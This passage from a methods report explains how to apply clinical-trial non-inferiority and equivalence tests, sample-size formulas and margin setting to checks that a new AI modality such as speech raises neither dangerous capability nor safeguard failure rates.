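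Before the test, the developer sets a *non-inferiority margin*, *m*, which is the largest worsening that would still count as no meaningful change. The developer assumes that the new modality is worse by at least *m* and rejects this assumption only if the confidence interval for the change excludes a worsening of *m* or more.

| What the developer is testing | What counts as worse | When the new modality passes |
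|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | A higher score | The interval excludes a rise of *m* or more |
| Safeguards | A lower score, or a higher failure rate | The interval excludes a fall in score of *m* or more |

With 100 prompts per model, GPT-Live's emotional-reliance result would fail a non-inferiority test at a margin of 5 or even 10 points, because the interval includes a 16-point drop. A small sample makes this test harder to pass, which gives the developer a reason to collect more evidence. If the developer only had to avoid finding a significant difference, a small sample would make passing easier.

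The closest medical comparison is non-inferior safety, a term used in the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). To establish it, a company shows that a treatment doesn't cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of a harmful reaction. The United States guidance, the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), covers only whether a drug works. Both normally use a two-sided 95% interval, which gives a drug that is worse by exactly the allowed margin a 2.5% chance of passing. The calculations below are somewhat more lenient, allowing a 5% chance.

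A dangerous-capability test is easier to pass when the model is clearly weaker in the new modality. In the earlier example of 150 questions re-run in speech, the score fell by 6 points, with an interval from a 12.5-point fall to a 0.5-point rise. This result passes with a 2-point margin because the interval excludes a rise of 2 points or more, even though it doesn't rule out equal ability.

The developer also needs a limit on the share of questions that only speech gets right. In that example there were eight such questions, or 5%, but allowing for chance, the true share could be as high as about 9%.

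An *equivalence test* presumes a difference of at least *m* in either direction, so the new version passes only if it is neither much better nor much worse. That makes sense for a compressed model sold as a substitute for the original. It is needlessly strict for dangerous capability, because a voice model that knew much less biology than its parent would fail. (A fall that large is still worth investigating, since the test itself may have gone wrong.)

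A difference can be statistically significant and still lie within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on English and Korean versions of a puzzle benchmark, with a margin of 10 points. Paired tests found significant differences for four models, but none was larger than 4.8 points, and all 12 models in the analysis passed the equivalence test. Whether the two sets of scores should count as equivalent depends on whether 10 points was a reasonable margin.

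Published claims about AI models rarely include a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model performed about as well as the original. None came with a margin set in advance or with the item-by-item results a reader would need to run the test. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false. OpenAI's three comparisons above also lack a margin set in advance and item-by-item results.

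### How many items the test needs

For paired yes-or-no items, the sample size needed depends on how often the two results differ. If the true difference is zero, the average change per item has a standard error of √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the share of items whose result differs and *n* is the number of items.

The *power* of the test is the chance that a new modality that is truly no worse will pass. The required number of items is

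*n* = (*zα* + *zβ*)² × *d* / *m*².

The accepted chance of a false pass determines *zα*, and the desired power determines *zβ*. For a one-sided 5% error, *zα* is 1.645, and for 80% power, *zβ* is 0.842, so (*zα* + *zβ*)² is about 6.18. If 8% of results differ, a 2-point margin requires 6.18 × 0.08 / 0.02², or about 1,240 items. A 5-point margin requires about 200.

| Share of items whose result differs | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 5-point margin |
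|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,090 | 770 | 120 |
| 8% | 4,950 | 1,240 | 200 |
| 17% | 10,510 | 2,630 | 420 |

At the regulators' stricter 2.5% error rate, the middle row's figures for 2 and 5 points rise to about 1,570 and 250.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. The bottom row matches the 150-question example, in which 25 results differed. If speech had really been as good as text in that example, the test would have had 80% power only for a margin of about 8 points or more.

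*d* is hard to guess from a test's difficulty. Singh measured how often compressed models' results differed from the originals' in 1,707 comparisons. They typically differed on 4.8% of questions in a graduate-level science test and 14% in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, even though the science questions were harder for the models. The overall median was 12%, but the median difference in overall score was only 2.2 points because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Adding a modality may well change more answers than compression does, so a developer should measure *d* in a small pilot before choosing the sample size.

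The formula assumes that the true difference is zero. If the model really scores one point higher in speech on a dangerous task and the margin is two points, the test has to detect the one-point gap between the true difference and the margin, which takes nearly 5,000 items in the 8% example. If the model scores six points lower in speech, about 75 items are enough.

Singh also uses this formula for equivalence tests, but it gives them only about 60% power, because a chance result in either direction can make the test fail. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a formula for equivalence trials that accounts for both directions. A similar correction raises the number of items from 1,240 to about 1,710.

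### Setting the margin

For a dangerous capability, the margin should depend on the parent's distance from the threshold. Let *T* be the score that marks the threshold, *U* the top of the confidence interval for the parent's score, and *e* an allowance for ability that better elicitation might reveal. The largest defensible margin is then

*m* = *T* − *U* − *e*.

Suppose the threshold is 60% and the parent scored 45% on 1,000 questions, with an interval whose upper end is 48%. Allowing 7 points for better elicitation leaves a margin of 5 points. If the parent had scored 52%, the interval would reach 55% and the margin would be −2 points. No improvement would then be small enough to ignore, and the parent's own verdict would be in doubt. The developer would have to reassess the model or apply the safeguards for a model above the threshold.

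A positive result from this formula is only an upper limit on the margin. The FDA similarly distinguishes the largest possible margin, which is the old drug's whole benefit over a placebo, from the smaller one it usually expects. In the European Medicines Agency's example, earlier trials put the old drug's benefit between 10 and 16 points. A margin of 4 points preserves at least 60% of the lower figure. The remaining 6 points allow for the old drug working less well in the new trial than it did before.

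A developer might choose a margin only because its test is big enough to meet it. The European Medicines Agency rejects this for medicines. It says that if no feasible trial can rule out an important difference, the company should admit that it can't show what it intended to. The agency's older guideline, which the draft is meant to replace, also requires a justification for each case and says that no single rule could cover every clinical situation.

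*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin that the data support instead of choosing one. For GPT-Live's emotional-reliance score, again assuming 100 prompts per model, that would be about 14 points. This is useful to readers, who can compare it with whatever margin they think is right. But it shouldn't decide the verdict, because a developer that sees the result first can find a reason to accept a 14-point margin.

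Margins for safeguards often have to be much smaller. If 1% of dangerous requests get working help in text, a 5-point margin would allow six times as many in speech. If the developer accepted the risk on the basis that no more than 2% would get through, and the parent model's failure rate could be as high as 1.5%, the margin is half a point. With that margin, if results differ on 1.5% of requests, the test needs about 3,700 requests.

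When applying the margin, the developer should compare each release with the model that had the full assessment, not with the previous release, because small increases in risk can add up over several releases.

### When no failures appear

A safeguard can pass every trial in a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper limit on *p* at about 3/*n*. No failures in 300 trials therefore means that the true rate is probably below 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials with no failures. If there is one failure, it takes about 474 trials to keep the limit below 1%.

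On prompts about extremism, neither ChatGPT Images 2.5 model let an unsafe image through, while the older model had a rate of 2.56%. That rate is consistent with one unsafe image in a set of just 39 prompts. With no failures in 39 prompts, a new model's true rate could still be about 7%, so the result is weak evidence that the new models are safer.

The same reasoning applies to GPT-4o's voice monitor, which caught every meaningful deviation from the approved voice in testing. OpenAI doesn't say how many clips it tested. If it tested 60, the monitor could still miss 5% of deviations.

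Even if safeguards fail on only 1% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting past them at least once. Before choosing the size of the test, the developer should decide how many attempts its safeguards have to withstand.

### Related items and repeated attempts

These formulas depend on the number of independent results, which in many tests is smaller than the number of trials. GPT-4o completed none of OpenAI's autonomy tasks in 100 trials, which would put its success rate below 3% if the trials were independent. But the trials covered only a handful of tasks, some of which were simplified versions of others. They are good evidence that GPT-4o would fail those tasks again, but much weaker evidence about autonomous tasks in general.

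Speech tests make it easy to mistake repeated clips for independent evidence, because one question can be played in many voices. Ten voices reading 100 questions produce 1,000 clips, but the test still has only 100 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a close parallel, a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the versions of each question gave 1.62. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping them by passage roughly tripled the standard error.

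The required sample grows with the square of the standard error, so if related items doubled that error, the earlier example would need nearly 5,000 items instead of 1,240. The figures from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* are for single scores, and the effect on a paired difference may be smaller. The developer should still check by grouping related items in its own analysis.

Repeating a question reduces chance variation in the model's answers. In one of the paper's examples, asking each of 198 questions ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats would add little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which questions are in the test. The paper advises against making the model's answers less random to get the same effect, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

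Dangerous-capability tests often count the best of several attempts instead of averaging them, because a person can also try several times. Both modalities must then have the same number of attempts. If a model solves a task 10% of the time in either modality, it will solve it at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. Comparing ten attempts in text with one in speech would make the model's success rate look 55 percentage points lower in speech.

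### Errors that make modalities look alike

Random grading errors make two modalities look more similar than they are. Suppose the true rate of unsafe answers is 5% in text and 10% in speech, and the grader mislabels one answer in ten at random. The measured rates are then 14% and 18%, so a true rise of 5 points is measured as 4. If the grader mislabels the same share *g* of safe and unsafe answers, the measured difference is (1 − 2*g*) times the true one. To rule out a true rise of 5 points with this grader, the developer must rule out a measured rise of 4.

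Errors that differ between the modalities can distort the comparison more. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same safety questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and the models' measured safety changed by about 5 to 20 points. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of the gap may come from the scoring. Gringras also found that using keywords to identify refusals would have changed four out of five findings and reversed some of them. A developer that converts a multiple-choice test into open-ended speech and switches graders could easily see a change this large even if speech itself had no effect.

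Regulators worry about trials that couldn't have detected a difference if there was one. The FDA points out that if a new drug and an old drug give the same results, it can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective". The European Medicines Agency notes that a sloppy trial makes it easier to falsely conclude that a drug is no worse than another, but not that it is better.

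In medicine, the ideal solution is to add a placebo group and check that the trial can detect a difference between the old drug and the placebo. A developer can similarly add a model known to be riskier. To check a safeguard test, it could use an early version without safety training, as OpenAI's red teamers did for GPT-Live. To check a capability test, it could use a model known to be more capable. If the test can't distinguish this model from the parent, similar scores in text and speech are very weak evidence that risk is no higher. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) proposes much the same check for safety scores that have no answer key. Under its proposal, the scores should respond to a known difference in safety and mostly reflect the model being tested rather than the judge.

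### Several risk areas at once

A developer that requires a model to pass in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement doesn't need a stricter error rate for each area. A model that is worse by at least the margin in one area has at most a 5% chance of passing there, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing all three. But a model that is no worse in any area will often fail at least one. With 80% power in each area and independent results, its chance of passing all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. Raising that to 80% requires about 93% power in each area, which takes roughly 1,930 items per area instead of 1,240.

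After a failure, the developer may want to run the test again. If a modality is worse by exactly the margin, it has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests. The developer should either plan for repeats and adjust the error rate, or add the new results to the old ones and report all of them.

A correction for the number of comparisons is necessary when the developer can choose which results to report. OpenAI's tables for ChatGPT Images 2.5 contain 60 comparisons with the older model, across ten rows, three outcomes and two new models. If nothing had changed, we would expect up to three to be significant by chance at the 5% level. OpenAI marks 12 as significant and states that it didn't adjust for the number of comparisons. Tools such as *evalci* (2026) can make the adjustment automatically, for example with Holm's method, which applies the strictest standard to the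 strongest result and relaxes it for each one after that.

Such corrections rightly make it harder to claim an improvement, but they also make it harder to detect a regression. A developer that applied one to an ordinary significance test and then announced that it had found no regressions would make the original mistake worse.

Combining the areas into one average would make the sample larger, but it could hide a serious problem. When Gringras had software split up questions and combine the answers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. Those changes average to a rise of one point. Similarly, a fall in biology could hide a large gain in hacking.

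### What more items can't fix

Adding test items narrows the confidence interval around a score, even a badly measured one. When Singh changed only the rule that software used to find the final answer in a model's text, the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. With 1,000 items, the 95% interval around either figure would be about three points each way. Weak elicitation is just as hard to detect from the statistics. If testers work hard to draw out a model's ability in text but set up the voice version poorly, a large sample will confirm a drop in score that a skilled user could reverse.

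The interval also applies only to the kinds of item in the test. For example, a test of 10,000 items that includes no spoken laboratory procedures does not measure the risk from them. OpenAI likewise says that its results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and to the safeguards as it tested them.

The margin may have little to do with harm. The European Medicines Agency expects a company to relate its margin to outcomes that matter to patients. For a biology test, that would mean estimating how many more people could make a dangerous substance for each extra point of score, and OpenAI's cards for GPT-4o, GPT-Live and ChatGPT Images 2.5 give no such figure. Novices' success might hardly change as a model's score rises from 30% to 50%, then climb steeply. In that case, a two-point margin would be harmless for a parent model at 30% but dangerous for one at 50%,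 and adding questions to the test wouldn't show where the climb begins.
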